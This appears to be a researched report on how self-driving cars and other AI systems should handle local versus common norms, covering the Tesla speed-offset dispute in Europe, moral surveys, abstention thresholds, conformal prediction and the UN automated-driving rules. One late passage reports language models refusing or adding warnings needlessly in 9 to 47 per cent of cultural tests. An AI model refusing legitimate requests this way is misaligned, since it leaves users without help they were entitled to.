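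The approval is provisional and was granted under an EU procedure for technology that does not fit existing rules. According to Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, the manufacturer must show that the technology is at least as safe as the current rules require. Other EU countries may recognise the Dutch approval on their own roads while they wait for a vote in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles, where every member state is represented.

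Two functions caused most of the trouble. Speed Offset lets the driver choose how far the car may exceed the limit it has detected, originally by up to 50 per cent. Contextual Max Speed lets the car adapt to surrounding traffic when it is unsure of the limit. On a street with a limit of 50 km/h, the full offset allowed 75 km/h. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car needs 2.25 times as much road to brake from 75 km/h as from 50 km/h.

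Tesla gave regulators two reasons for the offset: the system sometimes misreads the limit, and the driver needs a way to stop the car from going too slowly. Tesla also argued that a car that keeps strictly to the limit could disrupt traffic where other drivers don't, which is an argument for following local habit. Traficom acknowledged both reasons but noted that the offset also makes deliberate speeding possible. "Speeding is very common in Finland," said Jukka Juhola, a senior specialist at the agency, who added that regulators had to allow for the possibility that it would become very common among the system's users too.

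The Swedish Transport Administration, which runs the country's state roads, had already objected in a letter of 30 April. It asked the EU committee to vote against the system unless Tesla removed the system's ability to break speed limits. The administration argued that letting automated systems "systematically exceed legal speed limits" could undermine both the law and the safety benefits of automation. Reuters obtained the letter, and its report appears in Claims Journal as *Sweden May Oppose Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026). The Swedish Transport Agency, a separate body that represents Sweden on the committee, was still working out its position in June.

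Denmark and Estonia allowed the system anyway. A spokesperson for Denmark's road authority told Reuters that drivers are fully responsible, including for keeping to the speed limit. An Estonian official said that speeding remained a concern, but that Estonia had approved the system because the driver is ultimately responsible. Holding the driver responsible settles who pays the fine, but not how fast the car should go when the driver has set an offset and then left the speed to the software.

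The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels organisation that campaigns for safer roads, also objected. In September it called on the Commission and the member states to reject both speed functions. ETSC states its legal objection in the title of *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026). If the offset does breach those rules, local driving speeds do not justify it.

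Tesla later gave way on part of this. Germany's transport minister announced on 6 October that Tesla had agreed to a maximum offset of 10 per cent, according to *De +50 % à +10 %* (Tesla Mag, 2026), a report by a French trade site. The minister also promised to push for quick approval across Europe. RDW approved the change on 3 November, which *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) also reported. The offset now returns to zero each time the car starts. Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving because the German government considered the old name somewhat misleading.

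Finland recognised the approval of Tesla's FSD on 11 November. Drivers there still pay their own speeding fines, and Tesla Mag's *La Finlande autorise le FSD de Tesla* (2026) reports that Traficom expects further changes to help drivers stay attentive. The agency also said that its decision does not commit Finland to a position in the EU vote.

The EU committee held no vote at two earlier meetings and had still not voted by 1 December. Cyprus Mail's *EU delays meeting on Tesla’s assisted self-driving system* (2026) reports that the Commission moved the next meeting to 15 December, and ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) describes a vote on that date as possible. Approval needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 countries, with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. The first 11 countries to allow the system have 15.5 per cent, according to Fakti.bg's *Finland approves Tesla assisted driving*, and Italy,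 which has since begun a rollout, adds about 13. If Germany and France also voted in favour, that would make 14 countries with about 62 per cent, just short on both counts. If the committee rejects the system, the Dutch approval lapses after six months, along with the national approvals based on it, according to the Danish road authority.

If the committee votes to approve the system, the Commission must adapt the general rules to allow the technology. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which any manufacturer may use it. ETSC objects in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* that this makes the vote a major policy decision, taken in closed meetings where outsiders have no formal way to ask questions or give their views. People who want machines to follow the public's norms should share this concern, since pedestrians and cyclists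 have as much at stake as Tesla's customers.

### What the car learned and what people set

Tesla chose the maximum offset and the driver chooses a percentage below it, so the dispute over the offset isn't a case of a car applying American driving habits in Finland. RDW could therefore approve a new maximum without anyone retraining the car, and it reported no adverse effect on the car's driving. Tesla already varies driving styles by region. Drivers in the United States can choose modes named Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max, which European cars don't offer.

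Learning matters more below the ceiling. The system is end-to-end, meaning that a single unit handles steering, speed and so on, instead of separate functions. Traficom explains that the car keeps adapting to the situation rather than simply driving at the highest speed the offset allows, as cruise control would. This adaptation presumably comes from deep learning, and Traficom warns that such a system may perform poorly in situations it has not been trained for. Traficom was particularly concerned about overtaking on Finland's two-way main roads, where limits are mostly 60 to 100 km/h and bends and hills block the view.

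Contextual Max Speed combines a rule written by its designers with the habits of local drivers. The rule is that the car should adapt to traffic when the speed limit is uncertain, so its speed then depends on the drivers nearby. The car therefore picks up local habit without any training on local data, and it can speed if those drivers are speeding.

Regulators also had to decide how far evidence from one country counts in another. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs by the authority, over 3,000 hours on test tracks and public roads, and data from 1.8 million km driven in Europe with the system. By June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had covered a further 24 million km in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". RDW does not define "relevant". Even if no such incidents occurred, a system that averages one every 8 million km would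 have about a 5 per cent chance of driving 24 million km without one. This record also comes only from Dutch roads, so it may not show how the system performs in other countries.

Belgium approved Tesla's FSD based on the Dutch tests plus 5,000 km in one car, according to New Mobility News' *Sweden asks EU to reject Tesla FSD over speeding issues* (2026), which remarks that the Belgian landscape hardly resembles the Dutch one. InsideEVs reports that Greece's transport ministry similarly accused Tesla of citing "data from the other side of the Atlantic" but conceded that the system should greatly reduce accidents.

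In China, the learned part of the system may have caused more trouble. Tesla released a version for city streets there in February 2025. A month earlier, Elon Musk had told investors that China did not allow Tesla to send its driving video abroad and that the US government did not allow it to train the system in China, so Tesla was using internet videos of Chinese streets and simulation. Musk said bus lanes were one of the biggest difficulties, because the hours when cars may use them vary and cameras issue tickets automatically.

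After the release, owners posted videos and accounts of cars using bus and cycle lanes, and trade sites wrote about drivers who had received several tickets. These self-selected reports can't be used to estimate how often the cars make such mistakes, and some of the mistakes may have been the driver's. The reports also concern written rules more than customs. Bus lane hours are posted on signs, so a better map or sign reader would fix the problem without anyone deciding whose norm should count.

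### The case for local norms

Oliveira and colleagues, whose cooking experiment produced one agent for each of two cultural groups, make the most direct case for local norms. They argue that a universal moral code for machines is difficult and perhaps impossible to write, because cultures define morality differently. They propose that an agent should learn the values of the community it works in, as a child learns the values of the community it grows up in.

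A machine that doesn't adapt isn't neutral either, because it still follows the norms of the people it learned from. If a company trains a policy on Boston's drivers and sells it unchanged in Nagoya, which is cheaper than adapting it, the company has chosen Boston's norms for Nagoya without giving anyone there a say.

Safety is also a reason to follow local habit on the road. People cross, merge and overtake according to what they expect others to do, so a car that behaves unexpectedly can cause an accident while obeying every rule. Sisask and colleagues' simulated cars, which gave up their right of way on the main road, would confuse human drivers in this way. Tesla's claim about disrupting traffic is similar, but it is weaker than it looks because a car doing 50 where others do 57 is predictable. It mostly annoys the drivers behind it, though some of them may overtake dangerously. Tesla's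 argument depends on how much danger that adds compared with the danger of driving faster, which could be measured.

The argument from expectations relies on what people predict drivers will do, which may not be what they approve of. A pedestrian in a town where nobody stops will learn to wait for a gap, but would probably still prefer that drivers stopped. Machines that copy the drivers help keep the habit going. Machines that stopped could change it, since people would soon have different expectations if a third of the town's cars reliably stopped. This does not show that the transition would be safe.

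### The case for common limits

Sweden's objection to the offset defends local law against local habit. Swedes made their speed limits through their own institutions, so the limits are at least as much Swedish norms as the speeds Swedes drive. The dispute is therefore a poor example of universal principles overriding a culture, and the question of whom a car may sacrifice is a better one.

In June 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. The ninth prohibits any distinction based on personal features, such as age, gender or physical or mental constitution, when an accident is unavoidable. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The commission also said that genuine dilemmas depend on the situation and cannot be standardised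 in advance. In 2021 Germany wrote the ban on weighing people by personal characteristics into its road traffic law, for cases where an autonomous vehicle cannot avoid endangering one person or another.

The argument behind such a rule comes from human rights. Each person has a right to life and to equal treatment, and a right gives little protection if it disappears whenever most people would prefer otherwise. Germany's Constitutional Court reasoned similarly in 2006, when it struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. It held that the state would be treating the innocent passengers as mere objects in order to save other people.

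A norm can be just as objectionable when every country shares it. Moral Machine respondents in every country favoured high-status characters over low-status ones when they had to choose, so a car that faithfully learned local norms would rank an executive above a homeless person everywhere. Studying how norms differ between places would not reveal this problem.

Philosophers have objected more broadly to using surveys this way. David Hume pointed out that statements about what is the case do not by themselves yield statements about what ought to be, so even 40 million survey responses cannot by themselves establish what a machine should do. Abby Everett Jaques, in *Why the Moral Machine Is a Monster* (2019), adds that engineers choose a policy, whereas survey respondents choose the outcome of a single crash. Someone might save the younger of two people in one emergency and still reject a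 rule that makes every street more dangerous for old people.

Common limits reflect the values of the people who write them. The German commission drew on a constitutional tradition in which human dignity comes first, and people elsewhere may weigh things differently without being wrong. The rule against using personal features also covers little of everyday driving. Engineers must still look at how local people drive to decide how large a gap the car should leave or whether it should stop for someone at the kerb.

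### What the Moral Machine team claims

Awad and colleagues argue that even if ethicists agreed on how self-driving cars should handle dilemmas, the agreement would be useless if citizens rejected it and refused to use the cars. They do not claim that their survey shows what is right.

Awad and colleagues compared their results with the German commission's rules. The commission puts human life above the lives of animals, and respondents agreed. It leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many, and the team note that the public would strongly support this. The commission forbids distinctions based on age, but respondents strongly preferred to spare the young. Awad and colleagues say that policymakers need not follow public opinion on age, and have even less reason to follow it on gender, fitness or social status. But they add that policymakers who refuse to give children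 special status should be ready to explain why, and to face the backlash when a car kills a child in such a dilemma.

This modest claim withstands most of the philosophical objections, because a government can use a survey to forecast public anger without treating it as a source of moral truth. The forecast may still be inaccurate, since the dilemmas gave respondents no option to treat people equally, and Bigman and Gray found that most people choose that option when they have it.

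### A population that disagrees with itself

Both sides tend to speak of a place as if it had one norm. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) asked 1,002 American adults about a runaway train in a mine that would kill four miners unless somebody diverted it to a side track, where it would kill one. About 67 per cent judged the diversion permissible, so a machine that followed the majority would overrule the other 33 per cent.

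The gain from following a local majority can be small. Suppose that a common rule picks one of two options and a share *p* of local people prefer the other. Switching to the local preference satisfies *p* of the people and disappoints the remaining 1 − *p*, so

net gain = *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

If 67 per cent favour the local option, the gain from following it instead of the common rule is 34 percentage points, and if 55 per cent do, it is 10. There is nothing to gain if the local majority already agrees with the common rule, as is usually the case in the Moral Machine, where most preferences have the same direction in every country.

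A machine could be designed to represent everyone by choosing each option as often as people do. With the mine train, it would divert the train in two cases out of three. As with sparing the young, its choices would match people's less often than if it always followed the majority. It would also make someone's life depend on a random draw, which few of the people it is meant to represent would want.

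Another option is to let each user choose. The problem with this, as Speed Offset shows, is that the driver makes the choice but a cyclist may be harmed by it. Personal settings suit norms that concern only the user, such as how a household robot should greet its owner. The new version of Speed Offset at least defaults to the legal limit on every trip, so a driver who wants to exceed it must choose to do so each time.

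Majorities also depend on who gets counted. Companies record drivers, so the machine learns from people in cars, and pedestrians appear in the recordings only as things drivers react to. In the earlier example of town B, where drivers don't stop at crossings, the data might show a clear local norm even if most residents, including those too old or too young to drive, disliked it. Advocates of local norms should object to this as strongly as anyone, because the machine is supposed to learn the community's norm.

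The problem is less serious for conventions. A driver in Singapore who would prefer to keep right is still better off keeping left, because everyone else does. Dissenters lose little when a machine follows a convention but may lose a great deal when it follows a majority's view of whose life matters more.

### Different standards for people and machines

A population may also expect something different from a machine than from a person in the same position. Chen and Xie tested this by varying who was responsible in the mine. One group of participants judged a repairman who could divert the train, and another judged an advanced repair robot. A third group read about the same robot and were also told that the company's engineers had programmed it. The last group judged the engineers, and whether they should program the robot to divert the train.

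| Whom participants judged | Diverting is permissible (%) | Should divert (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1 | 73.1 |
| Robot | 71.1 | 78.7 |
| Robot programmed by engineers | 61.8 | 68.3 |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9 | 65.3 |

Participants judged the repairman and the robot about alike, since the 5.6-point gap on the second question could easily be chance. Approval changed more clearly when the description mentioned the engineers, falling by 9 to 10 points for the same robot doing the same thing. With about 250 people in each group, the true drop in the first column could plausibly be between 1 and 17 points. Compared with the repairman, the programmed robot got significantly less approval on the first question but not on the second, and the results for the engineers were borderline on both. The evidence for a general gap between humans and machines is therefore weak here,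 and the evidence that engineers face a stricter standard than a repairman is suggestive at best.

Earlier studies that Chen and Xie review found that people do judge humans and machines differently, but that the difference varies with the situation. When saving several people required using the victim as a means, more participants thought a robot should make the sacrifice than thought a human should. When the task was to share out scarce resources, people wanted an AI to choose fairness over the greatest total benefit more often than they wanted a human to. They also tended to blame a robot more than a human for doing nothing. A designer therefore can't correct for these differences with a single adjustment, such as making a machine slightly more willing to sacrifice people than its demonstrators were.

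These results matter for learned norms because the training data already reflect a choice about who is being judged. Recordings of drivers are evidence of how people behave. Moral Machine participants judge what a self-driving car should do, with no mention of its programmers. Bigman and Gray asked how cars should be programmed. Whom the question is about may explain part of the difference between such studies, but it can't explain Bigman and Gray's main result, because their forced-choice group also read about programming and still chose to save women.

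Chen and Xie offer two explanations for the stricter judgments. People may object to turning a tragic exception into a standing rule, or to handing such a decision to a machine at all. In the participants' written comments, the view that robots lack moral agency appeared in 7.6 per cent of answers about the plain robot and 12.4 per cent of those about the programmed one. The team used a language model to sort the comments and treats this analysis as tentative.

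The first explanation fits the Swedish letter well. A person who does 57 in a 50 zone decides for one car on one trip, but allowing it in software applies the decision to every car in the fleet. The Swedish Transport Administration used the word "systematically" for this. Jaques makes the same distinction between an act and a policy in objecting to the Moral Machine. People may be consistent in forgiving a habit in their neighbours while refusing to let a company build it into a product. However, the experiment was about a mine train, so it is a guess that people feel this way about speeding.

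Despite the shift, most participants in all four groups favoured diverting the train, so a machine that follows the majority would act the same way whichever group it learned from. A drop of 10 points would matter where opinion is nearly even, as with pushing someone off a footbridge, which about half of the respondents across 42 countries accepted. Chen and Xie's participants all lived in the United States, and the researchers say that the effect may not appear in countries with more collectivist values. So a norm model may need to learn separately, for each place, what people there expect of machines, which recordings of human behaviour cannot show.

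### Where the two sides agree

Hardly anyone argues that conventions should be the same everywhere. A self-driving car must keep left in Singapore and obey the local right-turn rule in New York, and a philosopher who distrusts surveys would agree on this with a researcher who wants machines to absorb local culture. Both also have reason to want the car to be predictable, because even a car that follows excellent principles fails to protect pedestrians' rights if it frightens them into stepping back under a bus.

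The German commission bans distinctions based on personal features as a matter of principle, and most of the public seems to want the same for gender, fitness and social status when a survey allows them to say so. Age is the exception, because opinion there depends heavily on how researchers ask. A government that follows the German rule on age would have to defend it against many parents.

Small, widespread lawbreaking is a harder case. The reason to follow local habit is strongest where people need to coordinate and everyone affected benefits, as when drivers take turns at a narrow bridge with no sign. Speeding is different because the driver saves the time while people outside the car bear much of the risk. On that reasoning, the car should keep to the legal limit unless it has plainly misread the sign. An offset of 10 per cent is a compromise between governments and a manufacturer. It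 allows 55 km/h in a 50 zone, which is still illegal, and neither local habit nor principle is a reason to choose 10 in particular.

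## When should a norm model decline to act?

A machine can weigh local habit against law and principle only if it has information about the local norm. Without that information, it can abstain, which means declining to act on the norm it learned elsewhere. Abstaining also has drawbacks, so the machine or its designers need a rule for when to abstain.

### Staying out, handing over, asking and playing safe

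A company that has recorded drivers only in town A can decline to offer its self-driving car in town B at all. The car then can't misjudge B's customs, but nobody in B can use it.

A machine can also hand over control to a person. This works well if the person is already paying attention, as a safety driver is. Someone reading in the driver's seat needs time to take over. If that takes ten seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels 139 metres first, probably past the crossing where the doubt arose. Handing over therefore works better for a whole trip or district than for an encounter with a single pedestrian. The person must also know the local norm, and a remote operator in another country may not.

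A machine that asks someone a question and acts on the answer stays in control. Britain distinguished this from handing over control in an October 2026 paper on self-driving cars for a UN working group, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. In remote assistance, a person supplies information while the system keeps driving, and in remote driving, the person drives. Asking is easier in a home, where a robot can ask its owner whether guests should take off their shoes, than on a road, where a car has no good way to ask a pedestrian about the custom.

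Finally, a machine can take a cautious action that would be acceptable under every plausible local norm:

cautious actions = (actions acceptable under norm 1) ∩ (actions acceptable under norm 2) ∩ …

At a crossing, for example, the car could slow down early and prepare to stop. People in A would accept that, and so would people in B, as long as it didn't brake so sharply that the car behind hit it. But the more norms the designers can't rule out, the fewer actions are acceptable under all of them. If it's unclear whether people drive on the left or the right, no lane is acceptable under both conventions.

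### Chow's rule

The standard rule for when a classifier should abstain comes from a 1970 paper by Chow. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states it with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, *c* for a refusal and 0 for a right answer. The classifier does best if it refuses whenever the probability of its most likely answer is 1 − *c* or less.

The same reasoning gives a rule for norms. If a machine acts on the norm it learned, its average cost is the chance of a mismatch with the local norm times the cost of a mismatch. If it abstains, it always pays the cost of abstaining. Acting is cheaper when

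chance of a mismatch × cost of a mismatch < cost of abstaining

and dividing both sides by the cost of a mismatch gives the threshold:

chance of a mismatch < (cost of abstaining) / (cost of a mismatch)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that abstaining carries a loss of 5 and a mismatch a loss of 100. The machine should then abstain when the chance of a mismatch is above 5/100, or 5 per cent. If the chance is 4 per cent, acting has an average loss of 4, so the machine should act, but at 6 per cent the average loss rises to 6 and it should abstain.

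The threshold can vary because *c* may depend on the situation. Pulling over on an empty street does little harm, but stopping in a motorway lane could do as much harm as a mismatch, in which case abstaining is never better than acting.

The probability used to decide whether to abstain has to describe the people where the machine operates. If an engineer instead uses the probability that a model trained in place A assigns to its own answer, say 0.99, a car in place B will almost never abstain, however different B is.

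### How many local observations are enough

If the threshold is 5 per cent, the engineer only has to show that mismatches are rarer than that and doesn't need to know the exact chance of one. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes the same point about Chow's rule for two possible answers. If the penalty for refusing is 0.2, the program only has to establish that an answer's probability is above 0.8, and whether it is 0.88 or 0.96 makes no difference.

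Suppose the engineer compares the model's answer with the local one in *n* independent situations and finds no mismatch. If the true rate were 5 per cent, the chance of such a clean record would be 0.95ⁿ. That is 5.1 per cent for 58 observations and 4.8 per cent for 59. So 59 local observations without a mismatch put the rate below 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The number depends heavily on how costly it is to abstain:

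| Cost of abstaining, if a mismatch costs 100 | Threshold (%) | Observations needed, without a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 299 |
| 5 | 5 | 59 |
| 20 | 20 | 14 |
| 50 | 50 | 5 |

Chow's rule uses only the best estimate of the chance of a mismatch and doesn't require the extra confidence. If all mismatch rates seemed equally likely beforehand, the estimate after *n* clean observations would be 1/(*n* + 2), which falls below 5 per cent at 19 observations. The other 40 observations are a precaution against a sample that is clean only by luck.

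Deciding what counts as an observation matters more than the arithmetic. Fifty-nine drivers in one queue are not 59 independent observations, because they copy each other and face the same crossing. Observations at crossings also don't show how people merge, so a car that relies on 20 separate norms would need about 1,200 observations, or about 60 for each norm.

Even when a model has learned a norm correctly, people's behaviour can fail to match it, because some people break the norm. If one driver in ten ignores it, the chance that 59 observed drivers all follow it is 0.2 per cent. The engineer therefore needs to compare the model with what residents think the norm requires in each situation, such as the majority answer of several people, rather than with the action of one driver.

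A test that allows one genuine mismatch needs 93 observations instead of 59. The engineer has to choose the plan before testing. Someone who plans for 59, sees one mismatch and carries on to 93 has about a 7.5 per cent chance, rather than 5 per cent, of approving a model whose true mismatch rate is 5 per cent.

Trying several abstention rules and keeping the one that passes causes the same problem. If ten rules each have a true mismatch rate of 5 per cent, and the engineer tests each on its own 59 observations, the chance that at least one passes is 39 per cent. Keeping that chance below 5 per cent would take 103 observations per rule. *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* (2026) measured this effect in simulations, with menus of rules of increasing complexity. The number of checked cases needed to approve a good rule tended to grow with the menu. It stopped growing when the rules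 had to answer at least 90 per cent of cases, because with so few abstentions allowed, a longer menu added no new rules.

### From abstaining to adapting

Local observations that contradict the learned norm also show what the local norm is, and the machine can switch to it using the methods described earlier for local road customs. Far fewer than 59 observations may be enough if the designers already know which norms are possible.

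Suppose that every town is like A, where 90 per cent of drivers stop for a waiting pedestrian, or like B, where 20 per cent do, and that a new town is equally likely to be either. Following A's norm in a town like B, or B's in a town like A, carries a loss of 100, and abstaining carries a loss of 5. By Chow's rule, a self-driving car should follow A's norm if the probability that the town is like A is above 95 per cent, follow B's if it is below 5 per cent, and abstain in between.

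The car starts at 50 per cent, so it abstains. If it sees two drivers stop, the probability becomes

0.9² / (0.9² + 0.2²) = 0.81 / 0.85 = 95.3%

and the car can follow A's norm. If it sees two drivers go past, the probability that the town is like A drops to 1.5 per cent. If one stops and one doesn't, it is 36 per cent and the car keeps abstaining.

The two mistakes are probably not equally serious. Driving on where people expect cars to stop could kill someone, while stopping where nobody does mostly annoys the driver behind. If the second mistake carries a penalty of only 20, the threshold for stopping is 5/20, or 25 per cent. After seeing one driver stop, the car would put the chance that the town is like B at 18 per cent, which is below the threshold, so it could begin stopping for pedestrians at once.

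This speed depends on assuming there are only two kinds of town. In a third kind, where half the drivers stop, the car might see six of twelve drivers stop and conclude with 97 per cent confidence that the town is like B. A designer can guard against this by having the car abstain when the observations fit none of the known norms well.

Giving a model a few local facts can also make it less accurate. *CultureScope* (2025) tested language models on questions about particular cultures and added facts about the culture to the prompt. Incomplete facts could lower a model's accuracy, which improved only when the prompt contained enough relevant knowledge. The amount needed differed between models. A team that adapts a model with a handful of local facts should therefore test it on local questions before letting it answer instead of abstaining.

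### Why a detector of unfamiliar inputs stays quiet

A machine could in principle detect when it is somewhere unfamiliar. Engineers build detectors to flag inputs that look too different from the training data. In a new city, such a detector might flag narrow lanes or unknown road signs.

These detectors examine only the situations, not the right answers to them, so they miss concept shift. Crossings and pedestrians look the same in towns A and B, so a detector that raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of situations in A will also raise an alarm in 5 per cent of situations in B. Improving the detector cannot make it raise alarms more often in B than in A.

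Detectors also raise alarms over changes that do little harm. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined supply-chain models during the COVID-19 pandemic. Three standard indicators detected a shift in all eight tasks, but the strength of the signal was almost unrelated to how much the models' reliability fell, with correlations of at most 0.19. The share of a model's reliance that falls on its single most important input was a much better guide, with a correlation of 0.85 over 16 tasks in nine fields. By analogy, a driving policy that decides whether to stop almost entirely from one cue, such as whether the pedestrian has stepped off the kerb, might be riskier to use in a new place than one that uses several. But 16 tasks is a small sample, and none of the supply-chain tasks involved norms.

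### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal prediction looks more promising, because it gives a mathematical guarantee about how often a model's answers include the right one. KnowNo, a system for robots that plan with a language model, uses it to decide when to ask for help. In an example from *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), someone tells a robot to put a bowl in the microwave, but there is more than one bowl, and the wrong one could damage the microwave or start a fire. The language model proposes several actions, and conformal prediction narrows them down. The robot asks for help if more than one action remains, and otherwise takes the one that is left.

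The narrowing takes three steps:

1. Engineers collect test cases with known right answers, say 99 of them. For each, they compute a score: 1 minus the probability that the model gave the right answer.
2. They sort the scores. For a 95 per cent guarantee, they take the 95th smallest, which might be 0.7.
3. In each new case, the robot keeps every action whose score is 0.7 or less, meaning that the model gives it a probability of at least 0.3.

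The guarantee holds if the new case comes from the same source as the 99 test cases, because its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The score is therefore among the lowest 95 at least 95 per cent of the time, and whenever it is, the right answer is among the actions the robot keeps.

The argument fails when the population changes. Suppose the 99 test cases come from A, and a car in B approaches a pedestrian. The model gives stopping a probability of 0.9 and driving on 0.1, so it keeps only stopping and doesn't ask. People in B may expect the car to drive on, but that answer's score of 0.9 would be among the highest in A's test cases. If many situations in B are like this, the scores from B won't spread evenly over the 100 places. The car also won't ask more often in B than in A, because the sets of answers it keeps depend only on the model and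 A's test cases.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that coverage, the share of cases in which the prediction set includes the right answer, can fall by no more than the distance between the old and new distributions of errors. If the right answer differs in a fifth of all situations and everything else stays the same, the distance is at most 0.2 and coverage could fall from 95 to 75 per cent. If the situations change but the errors don't, as when a robot starts further from an obstacle, the guarantee still holds, so covariate shift can be harmless. Measuring the distance after a change of norm, however, requires local answers.

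Robust versions of the method allow for only a small shift. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) aimed for 90 per cent coverage, for which the robust method tolerates a distance of less than 0.1. The measured distance was much larger in every unfamiliar setting and exceeded the chosen limit even in familiar ones. In nearly all cases, neither the ordinary method nor the robust one reached 90 per cent.

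Collecting the test cases locally restores the guarantee. Coverage of 95 per cent requires at least 19 cases, and with fewer the robot cannot rule out any action and must always ask for help. The robot-safety study suggests keeping separate data for people who disagree about what is safe, rather than merging their judgments. A guarantee calibrated on residents of B would then not have to average in judgments from A.

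Even a locally calibrated guarantee holds only on average. If crossings make up a tenth of all situations, a car could be right at only half of them and still reach 95 per cent by being right everywhere else. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) illustrates this weakness with regions of inputs where the right answer is less certain than elsewhere. It proposes training a second model to audit the first, as an alternative to retraining, and gives examples in which concept shift makes only some cases less predictable. An audit model could help a car drive normally in B but abstain at crossings there.

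### Language models that hold back in the wrong places

Language models already abstain when they refuse a question or add a warning. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether they do so when they should. The models were over-sensitive in 9 to 47 per cent of the relevant tests, and they fell into 64 to 92 per cent of the "cultural traps", questions that never mention a taboo but lead the model to break it. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B could state a taboo when asked directly but broke it when an English question only implied it.

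The models were also more cautious when the language of the question was distant from the culture it concerned, as with a question in English about a distant culture. That caution may be sensible when a tourist is asking, but it means that the language partly determines when the models abstain, whether or not they have learned the norm. Both models named here are small by the standards of late 2026, and frontier models may do better.

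Many evaluations can't detect this problem, because they prevent models from abstaining. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) reports that models sometimes refused to answer questions from the World Values Survey, especially on sensitive subjects such as abortion. To place the models on a map of cultural values, the researchers told them not to refuse and tried up to ten times to get a valid answer. Jin and colleagues did something similar by writing the start of each model's answer to a trolley problem. This is a reasonable way to measure a model's opinions, but testing whether the model holds back when its opinions don't fit the local population requires recording its refusals.

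### Where a self-driving car may drive

Carmakers decide when a car should decline to drive itself mainly by limiting where and when it can do so. These limits make up the car's operational design domain, which Irvine (2023) describes as the boundaries within which the system can drive safely. Standard lists for defining a domain cover weather, road features, and traffic as a whole. A car whose domain is dry motorways at up to 130 km/h has to hand over control or stop when it begins to snow.

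The domain is also central to the first global rules for automated driving, which the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must have an audited process for managing safety, show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor it on the road. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in a session report on GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) that the rules rely more on these duties than on fixed pass-or-fail tests.

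There are two versions, for two groups of countries. The first is a global technical regulation, which each government decides whether to write into its own law. In its analysis of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley expects that the United States almost certainly won't do so. The second is UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified them of the draft on 30 July 2026. The draft counts as adopted unless more than a fifth object within six months, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027.

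Under mutual recognition, a car approved in one country could be approved in many others with different customs, so the limits of its domain matter. According to Sidley, the draft requires manufacturers to describe geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting, other road users and "traffic context". That seems to leave room for local norms, but according to GlobalAutoRegs, WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick, pointed out during the drafting that the domain doesn't include a definition of traffic behaviour.

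This gap matters because most of the listed conditions are physical. A domain of "city streets with signals, up to 50 km/h, in daylight" covers the crossings that Pelé and colleagues filmed in both Strasbourg and Nagoya, although pedestrians in the two cities treat a red light very differently. Like a detector of unfamiliar inputs, such a domain excludes places that look different but not places where people behave differently.

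The working group has noticed the problem. Under draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a manufacturer may not have to change the domain to enter a new area that fits the domain's existing limits, provided the manufacturer has considered the conditions there. The draft treats areas with different traffic laws or behaviour separately. Even if that wording survives, the guidance only explains the rules and adds no duties. The forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

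Monitoring on the road could catch problems that the domain does not account for, but only if somebody reports them. The draft guidance sets thresholds for the critical occurrences that manufacturers must report. Sisask and colleagues' simulated cars often wrongly gave up their right of way without colliding, and real cars that did the same might never cross such a threshold.

Countries can also set their own limits. The EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, let member states regulate how these vehicles operate in traffic, so a country or city could still keep out an approved vehicle.

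### Waymo's city-by-city entry

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is holding back its driverless service in Tokyo while it collects local data. In December 2024 it agreed to work with the taxi company Nihon Kotsu and the taxi app GO. Since 2025 its cars have driven themselves on public roads in seven wards, always with a safety operator from Nihon Kotsu on board, according to the Chinese news site 环球网's *Waymo宣布拟2027年在东京落地无人驾驶网约车服务* (2026). Waymo plans to start the driverless service in 2027 with a small fleet and later expand to about 100 cars. The date depends on regulators and the results of further testing.

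The operators may matter as much as the recordings. A Tokyo taxi driver working as an operator would recognise a breach of local custom that an engineer from California might miss, and could intervene before it caused trouble. Each intervention, and each stretch of driving without one, also provides a local observation that the threshold calculation needs, though interventions are a more reliable record of danger than of rudeness.

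The published reasons for caution are mostly about the road itself. In *Waymo Aims to Launch in Tokyo in 2027*, a post on an automated-driving blog, Herger (2026) names left-hand traffic and streets much narrower than in the United States as the added challenge. The driving experiments showed that a map conveys both. Japanese law is a further obstacle because it still requires a person in the driver's seat (*Waymo to start Tokyo robotaxi service next year in Asia push*, The Business Times, 2026).

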